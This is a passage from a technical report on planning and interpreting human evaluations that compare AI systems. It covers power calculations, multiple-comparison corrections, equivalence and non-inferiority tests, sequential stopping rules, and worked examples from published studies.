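| Raters 0.01 instead of 0.02 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Raters 0.04 instead of 0.02 | 12.4 | 10.1 |

A large error in the assumed prompt variance component changes the MDE by about half a point. With 30 raters, doubling the rater variance component adds more than 2 points to the MDE and cuts the power at the 10-point threshold from 79% to 61%. A rater component of 0.04 isn't extreme. It means that individual raters' net win rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is equivalent to 10 points in their win rates if there are no ties.

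The share of ties matters less. If ties fell from 20% to 10% and all the extra variance went into the residual, the MDE with 30 raters would rise only from 10.2 to 10.4 points.

The rater component is also the hardest to estimate from a pilot, which may have only a few raters. Using 60 raters is a reasonable precaution because the MDE stays close to 10 points even if raters differ more than the company expected.

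### Testing several criteria or several candidates

Suppose the company tests five criteria, such as accuracy, tone and clarity, and plans to announce an improvement if any of them shows a significant difference at the 5% level. If the systems are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^5$, or 23%. Judgments from the same raters on the same answers are usually correlated, which lowers this chance but normally leaves it above 5%.

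A Bonferroni correction, which runs each of the five tests at the 1% level, keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%. The cutoff rises from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors, so the MDE rises from 2.80 to 3.42 standard errors. The required sample size is proportional to the square of this multiple, so detecting the same difference takes about 1.5 times the sample.

| Tests | Level for each test | Sample needed, relative to one test | MDE with 30 raters | MDE with 60 raters |
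|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.2 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 1% | 1.5 | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.7 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

The increase is slightly smaller at higher power. In Lee's calculations for 90% power, a comparison that needs 395 judgments at the 5% level needs 560 at the 1% level, or 1.4 times as many.

Increasing the number of prompts by 50% restores the original MDE only if the company also increases the number of raters by 50%. With 900 prompts and 45 raters, the MDE at the 1% level is about 10.1 points. If the company keeps its 30 raters, it needs about 1,790 prompts, roughly three times the original number, to return to 10.2 points.

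Testing several candidates against the same baseline takes more judgments, because each comparison needs its own. If five candidates share the 1,800 judgments, each gets 120 prompts with three judgments per prompt. If all 30 raters judge every candidate and each test uses a 1% significance level, the MDE is about 21 points, more than twice the threshold. The company would do better to drop the weakest ones after automatic tests and use its human judgments on the best one or two candidates.

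Holm's correction compares the smallest of five p-values with 1%, the next with 1.25%, and so on up to 5%, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It controls the overall risk of a false positive as well as the Bonferroni method does, and it never finds fewer significant results and sometimes finds more. The company needs no correction if it names one criterion in advance as the basis for its decision and treats the others as descriptive.

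No correction is needed either if the candidate must pass every test. For example, the company might require evidence that the candidate is more helpful and that it isn't appreciably less safe. A false alarm on one criterion then isn't enough to approve a bad candidate. Requiring both lowers the overall power, since two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Each test needs about 89% power to give an 80% chance of passing both.

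### What published evaluations could detect

Readers can estimate the MDE of a finished study by multiplying its standard error by 2.8, or half the width of its 95% confidence interval by 1.43. In the watermark study by Sander and colleagues, the interval for the net win rate ran from −0.8 to 1.5 points, so the MDE is between 1.6 and 1.7 points. In OpenAI's safety ratings, the difference between the systems had a standard error of about 0.012, so the comparison could detect a difference of about 0.03 points on the 0–3 scale. Both figures are too low if particular raters consistently favoured one system. The calculation doesn't use the observed difference, and Card and colleagues warn against using that difference to work out a study's power.

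Most evaluations are far smaller than these two. For their survey of EMNLP 2019, Card and colleagues simulated new studies with ratings that varied as much as those in several large datasets. The simulation had seven inputs, including how much workers differ in their response to each model. With three workers and 100 items, the most common design, a study was underpowered unless the difference was at least about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5). Even when ratings varied unusually little, detecting a difference of 0.05 took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

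This is harder to apply to individual papers, because 34% of the experiments in the survey didn't report the number of ratings per item and 28% didn't report the number of workers. Card and colleagues recommend using more workers per item. In their basic design every worker rates every item, so more workers per item also means more workers in total, and the recommendation doesn't necessarily conflict with the advice to collect few judgments per prompt.

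*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with a more objective task. Workers checked whether a summary contained particular facts from a reference summary, and they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75). The researchers grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic score for the share of the reference's words that a summary contains. Studies at the time typically used 50 to 100 items, which gave 80% power only when the gap was more than 5 points. For gaps of 1 to 2 points, power was about 20% with 100 items and 50% with 500.

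For a single fixed difference, five times as many items should raise power from 20% to about 70%. The increase was smaller, probably because some pairs with a gap in ROUGE hardly differed in the facts they included, and more items help little when there is almost no difference to detect.

The largest collection of past comparisons comes from translation. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had made over two years. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100, with about 600 judgments per system. For each language pair, the researchers sorted the comparisons by observed difference and found the difference above which 95% were significant, which they call the observed MDE. The table shows six of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons.

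| Translation | Significant comparisons | Observed MDE (points) | Median difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 30 of 153 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| English to German | 19 of 151 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| French to English | 3 of 140 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Japanese to English | 78 of 127 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Italian to English | 2 of 81 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| English to Swedish | 31 of 73 | 4.4 | 1.4 |

(The paper labels the larger number in each pair as insignificant comparisons, but the order of the rows and the Japanese figures make sense only if it is the total.)

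In nine of the ten language pairs, the median difference was smaller than the observed MDE. For those nine, lowering the MDE to the median difference would take about 3 to 31 times as many judgments, with English to French needing ten times as many.

The observed MDE is closer to the smallest significant estimate than to the usual MDE at 80% power, despite the strict 95% requirement. It uses observed differences, which are significant as soon as they pass the test's cutoff. In other translation datasets that Wei and colleagues examined, single judgments had standard deviations of 26 to 29 points. If Microsoft's ratings varied as much, 600 judgments per system would give a standard error of 1.5 to 1.7 points for the difference and an MDE at 80% power of 4.2 to 4.8 points. The comparisons were probably even less sensitive than the table suggests.

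These three studies predate most of today's AI assistants. Sample size still affects power in the same way, but typical study sizes and typical gaps between systems may have changed.

Lee's preprint of January 2026 has newer evidence on chat assistants, though it covers few pairs of models. Lee included pairs from Chatbot Arena only if they had at least 200 votes. A study with 200 independent votes can detect a margin of about 10 points with 80% power. Six of the 34 pairs had margins of 10 points or less, with a median of 7.2 points. Detecting a margin of 7.2 points with 90% power requires about 506 decisive votes. In MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions, three of 15 pairs had margins of 10 points or less. Their median was 3.7 points, which requires about 1,900 decisive votes for the same power.

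These proportions are very uncertain. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 7% to 35% for Arena and from 4% to 48% for MT-Bench. Lee's table doesn't support his claim that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench produce larger margins.

| Position among pairs, from smallest margin | Chatbot Arena (points) | MT-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8.2 | 4.7 |
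| 25th percentile | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| Median | 32.1 | 28.5 |

MT-Bench has the smaller margin in every row, but with 15 pairs, its 10th percentile depends on one or two of them. Arena's 10th percentile is also uncertain, since Lee's separate analysis of ties gives 13.3 points. The data still show that some pairs of models are too close for 500 votes to separate, even if how common such pairs are is uncertain.

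### Why 50 examples can seem sufficient

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that 50 articles are enough to establish which model people prefer, a much more encouraging result. They hired seven proofreaders to rank summaries by GPT-4 and two weaker models, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM, for 100 articles from each of three news collections. The researchers then drew 1,000 smaller sets of 25 or 50 articles from each 100. Every set of 50 produced the same preferred model as the full 100.

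The size of the differences explains much of this. On one news collection, GPT-4 beat StableLM 79% of the time. Detecting that 29-point margin with 80% power takes only about 24 independent judgments, so 50 articles are more than enough. StableLM beat FlanT5 only 54% of the time, and detecting that 4-point margin takes more than 1,200 judgments. With 100 independent judgments, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 64%, so the study can't establish which of the two people prefer.

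Drawing smaller sets from the same 100 articles also tests only whether part of the sample agrees with the whole sample, and another 100 articles might favour the other model. Even on this easier test, it is hard to see how none of the 1,000 sets favoured FlanT5. If each article counted as one win or loss, nearly a quarter of random sets of 50 should have done so. Averaging three independent proofreaders would reduce that to about one in six.

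Shaib and colleagues leave open how many examples it takes to measure the strength of a preference. They also found that the preferred model could depend on the question. StableLM won 21% of comparisons with GPT-4 on overall preference but 76% when the proofreaders judged which summary best captured the main details. A company choosing between very different models can use a small test if it asks evaluators the right question. Alignment researchers comparing two versions of one model will often see differences closer to the 4-point margin.

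### Recent studies that report their sensitivity

Some recent papers publish the power calculations behind their designs. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) used a power curve to plan a listening test of 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Each listener chose between two systems' versions of a recording 30 times. In simulations, power was 76% with 40 listeners, 87% with 60, 92% with 80 and 95% with 100. The researchers aimed for 100 listeners and recruited 106, who made 3,180 judgments for $1,060 in total.

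The 95% power in that study is the probability of recovering a stable ranking of all 24 systems, including the top five, not the probability of detecting a difference between one candidate and one baseline. With 276 possible pairs, each pair received fewer than 12 judgments on average, which alone could detect only a margin of about 41 points or more. The ranking model can detect smaller margins because it also uses indirect comparisons through other systems.

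Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 choices that language models made between descriptions written by people and by AI, to test whether five models favoured their own text. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points and wasn't significant. He reports a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 3.4 points at 80% power. He also plots the power curve, which shows that the test had a 97% chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points if one existed.

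The curves for a future study show that having few models limits power, just as a small pool of raters does. With five models and one set of items, raising the number of trials from 200 to 3,000 per writer-judge combination increases the power to detect a 5-point advantage from 66% to 85%. Using eight models with 200 trials per combination gives 86% power and takes 12,800 trials in total, compared with 75,000 for the larger five-model design.

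## What significant and non-significant results show

A statistically significant result doesn't show that the observed difference is accurate, and in a small study a significant estimate is usually too large.

### Exaggerated and reversed results

Card and colleagues illustrate this with their two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. In a sample of 25, the exact sign test requires at least 18 people (72%) to choose the better system, so a study of that size can't both find a significant difference and estimate it correctly. Across many such studies, the significant ones would show an average preference of about 76%. With 100 people, 61% is enough for significance, and the average among significant studies is about 66.5%, close to the true 65%.

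Card and colleagues follow Gelman and Carlin (2014) in calling an exaggerated estimate a Type M (magnitude) error and an estimate in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Both errors are more common when the true difference is small. The table assumes independent judgments and a true decisive win rate of 52%, a margin of 2 points.

| Decisive judgments | Power | Average margin among significant results (points) | Significant results that favour the wrong system |
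|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 11.9 | 13% |
| 500 | 14% | 5.5 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 43% | 3.0 | under 0.1% |
| 4,906 | 80% | 2.2 | under 0.1% |

With 500 judgments, a margin must be at least 4.4 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction is therefore more than twice the true margin, and those results average nearly three times the true margin.

The company's own study has the same problem. If the candidate is really 4 points better in net win rate, the company has about a one-in-five chance of a significant result, and the average significant estimate would be about 9 points. About a quarter of the significant estimates would be 10 points or more, large enough to make a money-losing switch look worthwhile.

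The exaggeration comes from reporting only significant estimates. If the company reported every estimate, they would be right on average. Card and colleagues found conditions that can produce this exaggeration in automatic benchmarks. On MRPC, a test with 1,725 items, papers that claimed a new record reported an average gain of 0.63 points, but Card and colleagues estimate that the test could reliably detect only gains of about 1.6 points or more. They advise scepticism about any significant improvement on MRPC.

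Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be a false alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are better than their baselines and the other 80 are no different. With 80% power, 16 of the better candidates and about 2 of the equal ones produce a significant result in their favour. With 20% power, only 4 of the better candidates do, along with about 2 of the equal ones, so a third of these results are false alarms.

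A team can estimate the risk of both errors before it starts by running the usual power simulation and recording the average size and the direction of the significant results.

### When a significant difference is large enough

The company's hypothetical result was a net win rate of 10 points with a standard error of 3.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so the candidate is very probably better. But the interval includes both 4 points, which wouldn't justify the switch, and 16, which easily would.

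To show that the improvement exceeds the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), the company needs a minimum-effect test. This replaces the usual null hypothesis of no difference with the hypothesis that the true difference is at most the SESOI:

$$H_0: D \le 10 \qquad H_1: D > 10, \qquad z=\frac{\hat D-10}{\text{SE}}.$$

If the company cares only about improvements, Riesthuis and Cribbie allow it to reject the null hypothesis when the whole 90% interval lies above the SESOI. If it also wants to test for a decline of more than 10 points, they recommend the 95% interval, because two separate tests at the 5% level could together give false alarms almost 10% of the time when the SESOI is small compared with the noise. With the 95% interval, the company's estimate would have to be above 17 points.

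*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) gives the example of a company that tests a sales pitch and considers differences below $10,000 a month per branch too small to matter. The pitch raises sales by $18,000 with a standard error of $3,000. The 95% interval runs from about $12,100 to $23,900, so the company can conclude that the gain is large enough to matter.

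Minimum-effect tests need far more data than tests against zero, because the true difference is closer to the SESOI than to zero. If the candidate is 14 points better, as the company's engineers expect, the true difference is only 4 points above the 10-point SESOI. With 20% ties, 80% power requires about 3,800 independent judgments, roughly 12 times as many as showing that the candidate is better at all. The company would also need at least 98 raters, even with unlimited prompts. If the true difference is exactly 10 points, the test will succeed only 2.5% of the time, however large the sample.

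Researchers who use minimum-effect tests often overlook the power of those tests when they plan. Riesthuis and Cribbie found 30 power analyses in studies with minimum-effect tests, and only 7 were for the minimum-effect test itself.

The company doesn't always need to pass such a test before switching. If its threshold already includes all the costs, and a mistaken switch is no worse than a missed opportunity of the same size, it could switch whenever its best estimate is above 10 points. The stricter test makes sense if the switch is hard to reverse, or if the company wants to claim publicly that the improvement is at least 10 points.

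### What a non-significant result leaves open

Researchers very often treat a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect, according to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. In its example, researchers want to show that carrying heavy boxes doesn't affect people's mood. The average mood score is 4.55 among the 15 people who carried boxes and 4.87 among the 15 who didn't. The p-value is 0.42, so the researchers write that mood did not differ.

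The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.99 to 0.35. If half a point is enough to matter, the study hasn't ruled out a harmful effect. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval would run from −0.50 to −0.14. The difference would then be significant, which would show that carrying boxes affects mood. The researchers could also conclude, by a very narrow margin, that the effect is smaller than half a point and therefore too small to matter.

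*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether discussing dilemmas with an AI system made people's values and advice more alike. The 200 participants either had these discussions or read a fixed text. The paper reports a change in values "without detectable convergence", which is more accurate than reporting that no convergence occurred. Readers still need a confidence interval or a minimum detectable effect (MDE) to know how much convergence such a study could have missed.

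### Power calculated from the observed result

After a non-significant result, a researcher may check whether the study was too small by calculating its power to detect the difference it observed. Card and colleagues advise against this. For a given test, this "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no new information.

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
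| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

A result exactly on the border of significance has an observed power of about 50%, so every non-significant result has less, whether the study had 50 judgments or 50,000. A researcher who used observed power to explain null results would conclude that all of them came from studies that were too small.

The MDE is more useful because it depends on the design, not on the observed difference. Jisun reports it when interpreting attempts to remove a language model's empathy. For two of the three models, the tests used 15 prompts and could detect only changes of about one point or more on a 1-to-7 scale, so Jisun claims only that those models showed no large effect. The scores came from an AI judge, but the same reasoning applies to human raters.

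The MDE can't replace the confidence interval, though. Suppose the company's study, which has an MDE of about 10 points, finds a net win rate of 7 points, just short of significance (p = 0.054). The confidence interval runs from about 0 to 14 points, so a 10-point improvement is quite plausible, but a reader who sees only the MDE might conclude that it is unlikely.

### When raters miss known differences

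All these calculations assume that raters notice the quality the researchers want to measure. Jisun tested this assumption with six volunteers before interpreting their judgments of a model altered to sound warmer. Jisun wrote eight pairs of messages that differed in warmth and eight that differed in how well they showed understanding. The volunteers performed close to chance on both, picking the warmer message in 23 of 42 decisive judgments and the more understanding one in 21 of 47.

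The volunteers also compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the original model and one from a version altered to sound warmer. Of their 48 judgments, 16 favoured the original, 13 favoured the altered version and 19 were ties. Jisun describes the effect on people as unmeasurable with this panel, because raters who miss a deliberately introduced difference could easily miss another one. The results therefore don't show that people fail to notice the alteration.

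The failed check is a non-significant result from a small sample. If the 42 judgments were independent, the volunteers' true success rate on warmth could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Two of the six passed the warmth check individually, so the panel may have had some ability to recognise warmth. Jisun says only that the panel didn't demonstrate enough of this ability. Even with a perceptive panel, 48 judgments of the altered model would have revealed little, since the 95% interval for the net win rate runs from about −28 to +16 points.

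Such checks matter most when a company hopes to find no difference. A company looking for an improvement has a reason to hire good raters, because careless ones make a real improvement harder to detect. But careless raters' random choices also push the net win rate towards zero, which helps a company that wants to show its candidate is no worse. The company could guard against this by mixing in pairs where one answer has a known flaw, about the size that would matter to users, and setting in advance how often raters must prefer the better answer.

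### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter. It starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists. In the words of *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, it asks whether the observed effect is "surprisingly small" under that assumption. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin $\Delta$. The company could use its SESOI of 10 points.
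2. Test whether the true difference is above $-\Delta$. At the 5% level, this requires $(\hat D+\Delta)/\text{SE} > 1.645$.
3. Test whether the true difference is below $+\Delta$, which requires $(\hat D-\Delta)/\text{SE} < -1.645$.
4. Conclude that the systems are equivalent within the margin only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. Running two tests doesn't require a multiple-comparisons correction, because both have to succeed. A candidate that is really 10 points worse will pass the test against −10 only 5% of the time, however easily it passes the other.

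If the systems are really equal, the study can still fail on either side. For 80% power, each test may therefore fail only 10% of the time, which requires a margin of $1.645+1.28$ standard errors. With a share $t$ of ties, the number of independent judgments is

$$N\approx\frac{8.56\,(1-t)}{\Delta^2}.$$

With 20% ties and a 10-point margin, the company needs about 685 independent judgments, slightly more than the 628 it needs to detect a 10-point improvement.

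The formula overstates power if the systems differ slightly. With 685 judgments, power falls from 80% to about 73% if the true difference is 2 points, and to about 42% if it is 5 points. If the candidate is 10 points worse but careless raters make half of the decisive judgments at random, the baseline will appear to be only 5 points better. The company would then wrongly declare the systems equivalent about 42% of the time instead of 5%.

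Repeated judgments from the same prompts and raters also reduce the power of equivalence tests. If the systems are equal, the company's design with 600 prompts and 30 raters has about a 73% chance of showing that they differ by less than 10 points. It has no chance of showing that they differ by less than 5 points, because its 90% interval extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate and can't fit inside that margin even if the estimate is zero. Reaching 80% power for the 5-point margin would take at least 69 raters, even with unlimited prompts.

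### Non-inferiority tests

Often the company only needs to know that the candidate isn't appreciably worse. If a new method makes answers safer, for example, the company may be content to show that they are about as helpful as before, and it would be pleased to find that they are more helpful. A non-inferiority test uses only the lower margin. The company concludes that the candidate is not worse by more than $\Delta$ if

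$$\frac{\hat D+\Delta}{\text{SE}} > 1.645,$$

which is the same as the lower end of the 90% interval being above $-\Delta$. Only one test can fail, so the number of judgments for 80% power is smaller:

$$N\approx\frac{6.18\,(1-t)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The table gives the number of independent judgments for both tests when the systems are equal.

| Margin (points of net win rate) | Equivalence, 20% ties | Non-inferiority, 20% ties | Equivalence, 80% ties | Non-inferiority, 80% ties |
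|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 685 | 495 | 171 | 124 |
| 5 | 2,740 | 1,980 | 685 | 495 |
| 2 | 17,130 | 12,370 | 4,280 | 3,090 |

A stricter 2.5% significance level would raise the required sample from 495 to 628. Detecting a 10-point improvement with the usual two-sided test requires the same sample, because in both cases the company has to distinguish two values 10 points apart.

The test needs fewer judgments if the candidate is truly better. With a 10-point margin and 20% ties, the company needs about 290 judgments if the candidate is 3 points better and about 770 if it is 2 points worse.

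Safety is harder to test because the margin has to be small. The company decided to accept a rise of at most half a percentage point in unsafe answers to sensitive prompts. Suppose raters mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and the two systems get different verdicts on 7% of prompts. If the systems are equally safe, a non-inferiority test with 80% power requires about 17,300 sensitive prompts. A 2-point margin would reduce that to about 1,080, but it would allow 4,000 more unsafe answers a month.

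The company is more likely to show non-inferiority if the new method actually improves safety. If the candidate gives one percentage point fewer unsafe answers, the distance from the margin triples to 1.5 points and the required number falls to about 1,900. Any improvement that is significant at the 5% level also passes the non-inferiority test. In OpenAI's comparison of two training methods, the confidence interval for the difference in average safety ratings was entirely above zero, so the new method would pass with any margin. The company should still test the rate of unsafe answers separately, because the average rating can improve even if the worst answers become more common.

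### Equivalence in practice: a hidden watermark

Sander and colleagues used an equivalence test to show that people don't notice TextSeal, their hidden watermark for AI-generated text. A language model answered 2,000 questions in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, once with the watermark and once without. Three annotators compared each pair of answers. They needed native-level fluency, postgraduate education and at least two years of experience. They could prefer one answer or call both equally good or equally bad, and the researchers counted either "equally" verdict as a tie.

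The researchers set a margin of 5 points for the net win rate. The table shows their results after a majority vote on each pair. The intervals for individual languages are calculated from the published counts.

| Language | Ties | Net win rate of watermarked answers (points) | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.5% | −1.1 | −2.5 to 0.3 | Yes |
| Arabic | 61.8% | +2.0 | −1.2 to 5.2 | No (p = 0.06) |
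| Chinese | 84.2% | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 | Yes |
| Hindi | 82.0% | +0.2 | −2.0 to 2.4 | Yes |
| Japanese | 72.7% | +1.3 | −1.4 to 4.0 | Yes |
| All | 79.0% | +0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |

The difference between Arabic and English is about 3 points and isn't significant (p = 0.14), so the Arabic result doesn't show that the watermark is more noticeable in Arabic. Arabic narrowly failed the test partly because its annotators declared fewer ties, which widened the interval. If anything, they slightly preferred the watermarked answers, so the result would easily pass a non-inferiority test. In general, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the groups differ.

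Sander and colleagues give no reason for choosing 5 points, which is a common omission. In the review of 122 equivalence studies that Riesthuis and Cribbie describe, 51 stated their margin clearly but didn't justify it. Riesthuis and Cribbie suggest that some researchers run an equivalence test only after an ordinary test turns out non-significant, which could explain the missing justifications.

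A margin of five points is quite generous when so many comparisons are ties. Only 13.5% of the English comparisons were decisive. If the watermark had a true net win rate of −5 points at that tie rate, people who had a preference would choose the ordinary answer about 69% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. A company that adds a watermark to billions of answers might care about one additional disappointing answer in 20, whereas a regulator might accept that in exchange for being able to identify AI-generated text.

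The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact margin, because the overall interval would fit inside a margin of 1.5 points. The conclusions for individual languages are more sensitive to the margin. With a 3-point margin, English and Hindi would pass and the other three would not.

The study is less convincing about whether the annotators would have noticed a real difference. Sander and colleagues don't describe testing them on pairs with known differences. They call agreement high because at least two of the three annotators chose the same option in 88% of pairs, but if all three had chosen at random among the four options, at least two would have matched in 62.5% of pairs. In Japanese, all three agreed on only 17% of pairs.

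Majority voting may also have hidden slight preferences. Suppose annotators independently choose the watermarked answer 5% of the time, the ordinary answer 10% of the time and a tie otherwise. The net win rate is −5 points for individual votes but only about −2 after a majority vote, because a single vote for the ordinary answer is usually outvoted by two ties. The distortion is smaller when annotators agree more or choose ties less often, so it is hard to know how much it affected this study. Analyzing the individual votes, while allowing for the correlation between votes on the same pair, would avoid the problem.

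The result also applies only to the kind of answers the annotators saw, which were short explanations in plain prose. On coding benchmarks, Sander and colleagues found that scores dropped by one to two points with the watermark, although repeated runs suggested that the drop was within normal variation.

### Reading a confidence interval

Isager and Fitzgerald recommend testing at the same time whether a difference is above the SESOI, below its negative counterpart, or between the two. An analyst can conclude that the difference is beyond the SESOI if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the upper limit or below the lower one, and that it is inside if the whole 90% interval lies between them. Adding the other two tests does not reduce the power of the equivalence test.

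The table uses the company's SESOI of 10 points and includes zero to cover ordinary significance tests. If the company tolerates smaller losses than gains, it should replace −10 with its own limit. The hypothetical result of 10 points belongs in the second row. If the result is inconclusive, the company can collect more data, but checking for significance after each batch will raise the false-alarm rate unless the test allows for repeated checks.

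| Position of the interval | Example (points) | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 10 | 12 to 22 | The candidate is better by enough to justify switching. |
| Above zero, but includes 10 | 3 to 17 | The candidate is better, but perhaps not by enough. |
| Between zero and 10 | 1 to 8 | The candidate is better, but not by enough to justify switching. |
| Includes zero, between −10 and 10 | −4 to 6 | Any difference is too small to matter, and either system could be slightly better. |
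| Includes zero and 10, but not −10 | −4 to 13 | The candidate is not worse by 10 points or more. It could be equal, slightly worse or worth switching to. |
| Includes zero and −10, but not 10 | −13 to 4 | The candidate is not better by enough to justify switching, and it could be much worse. |
| Includes −10, zero and 10 | −14 to 15 | The study is too imprecise to support a decision. |
| Between −10 and zero | −8 to −1 | The candidate is worse, but by less than 10 points. |
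| Below zero, but includes −10 | −17 to −3 | The candidate is worse, perhaps by 10 points or more. |
| Entirely below −10 | −22 to −12 | The candidate is worse by more than 10 points. |

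## Getting more power from a fixed rating budget

Spreading the same number of judgments over more raters and prompts costs little, so the company should do that first. It can then try to use fewer judgments by stopping early, adding automatic scores or choosing its prompts differently.

### Planned looks at the data

Suppose the company runs its usual test after each third of the judgments and stops as soon as the p-value is below 5%. If the systems are equal, it has three chances of a false alarm, and the overall risk of one is about 10.7%. This is less than three times 5% because each test reuses the earlier data. If the company kept collecting judgments and testing without limit, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

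The Pocock correction applies the same stricter threshold at every look. With three equally spaced looks, the company stops only if the p-value is below 0.0221, which takes an estimate of 2.29 standard errors instead of 1.96. This reduces power, so the company must plan for about 17% more judgments than with a single test, though it often stops before collecting them all.

The company can also stop for futility, when a significant result has become unlikely. Wei and colleagues stop if the p-value is above 0.5. The table shows the average number of independent judgments for a company that would need 628 with a single test. With three looks, the company plans for at most 732, in batches of 244.

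| True net win rate (points) | Single test | Three looks | Three looks, with futility stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 628 | 720 | 430 |
| 10 | 628 | 510 | 450 |
| 14 | 628 | 380 | 360 |

If the systems are equal, futility stopping ends half of studies after the first batch. But it can also end a study in which the better candidate had an unlucky start. When the candidate's true lead is 10 points, this happens after the first batch in 13% of studies, and power falls from 80% to about 74%. Stopping for futility doesn't show that the systems are equal, because with 244 judgments the 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points either side of the estimate.

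Wei and colleagues simulated these procedures by resampling judgments from Microsoft's translation comparisons. Interim testing needed about 990 judgments per comparison to match the average power of a single test with 1,200, a saving of 18%. They read this figure off a graph, and it probably refers to the version with futility stopping, since they call the gain without it slight. With three times the budget, the saving was 27% or 28% (the paper gives both figures).

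Most of Microsoft's comparisons had either very small or very large differences, which are the ones that stop early, so the average saving could be quite different for a company with another mix of candidates. Stopping for futility also gave the procedure less power to detect small differences than a single test with the same average number of ratings. That is acceptable if small differences don't matter.

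Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated lead. In the example, the candidate needs an observed lead of at least 13.1 points to stop the study after the first batch, so every such study overstates a true lead of 10 points. This matters if the company compares the estimate with its 10-point threshold.

The company's judgments are correlated within prompts and raters, so its standard error at each look has to account for both. If the same 30 people work on every batch, the first 600 of the 1,800 judgments provide half of the study's information, because later batches don't reduce the error from differences between raters. The Pocock threshold still keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%, because the results at the three looks are more strongly correlated than the threshold assumes.

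### Tests that allow any number of looks

Wei and colleagues mention tests that stay valid after any number of looks at the results, but consider them mathematically difficult to apply. Some of these tests can be easily understood as a bet in which the company starts with €1 and bets on the candidate in every decisive judgment. To detect a win rate of 56.25%, it multiplies its money by 1.125 after each win and by 0.875 after each loss. If the systems are equal, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore declare a difference as soon as it has €20, however often it has checked the results. To test in both directions, it starts with 50 cents on each system.

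The amount of money at any point is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no difference. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that such a bet is equivalent to a test by the statistician Abraham Wald, without his rule for accepting the null hypothesis.

The freedom to stop at any time reduces power. If the true win rate is 56.25%, the two-sided bet takes about 480 independent decisive judgments on average, slightly fewer than the 502 in a fixed study, but the number varies widely. By the 502nd judgment, the bet has succeeded only about two-thirds of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed test. If the true win rate is below about 53%, the bet tends to lose money and usually never succeeds.

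Betting on one judgment at a time is also invalid when each rater makes many judgments, because a rater who has chosen the candidate ten times will probably choose it again. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) provides tests for observations that are correlated within groups. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, bets on independent blocks of questions. The company could similarly place one bet per rater, as long as no two raters share a prompt.

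*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes an older rule for ending an ordinary study early. Each time the company checks the results, it calculates the chance that its final test would be significant if every remaining decisive judgment were a coin flip. If it stops only when this chance is above 90%, its false-alarm rate is at most 5.6% (5% divided by 0.9).

Recent applications of sequential tests to language models mostly use automatic scoring. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to a fixed bank of questions and warns that its simplified algorithm isn't valid in general. No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many ratings these tests save when people compare responses side by side.

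### Automatic scores as a supplement

Automatic scores cost so little that the company can score answers to 100,000 prompts and ask people about only a few. The estimate still comes from human judgments, but the automatic scores can serve as a control variate, a known quantity that helps to remove noise. If the prompts people judged happen to suit the candidate, its automatic scores will tend to be higher on those prompts than on the full set, and the analyst can lower the human estimate accordingly.

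The possible gain depends on how well the score predicts human judgments and how much people disagree. Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance across answers of the average person's judgment, and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance between people who judge the same answer. With one judgment for each of $n$ answers, the variance of a plain average is $(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_a^2)/n$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the average person's judgment, the score explains a share $\rho^2$ of the first part and none of the second. The variance falls to

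$$\frac{\sigma_f^2(1-\rho^2)+\sigma_a^2}{n}.$$

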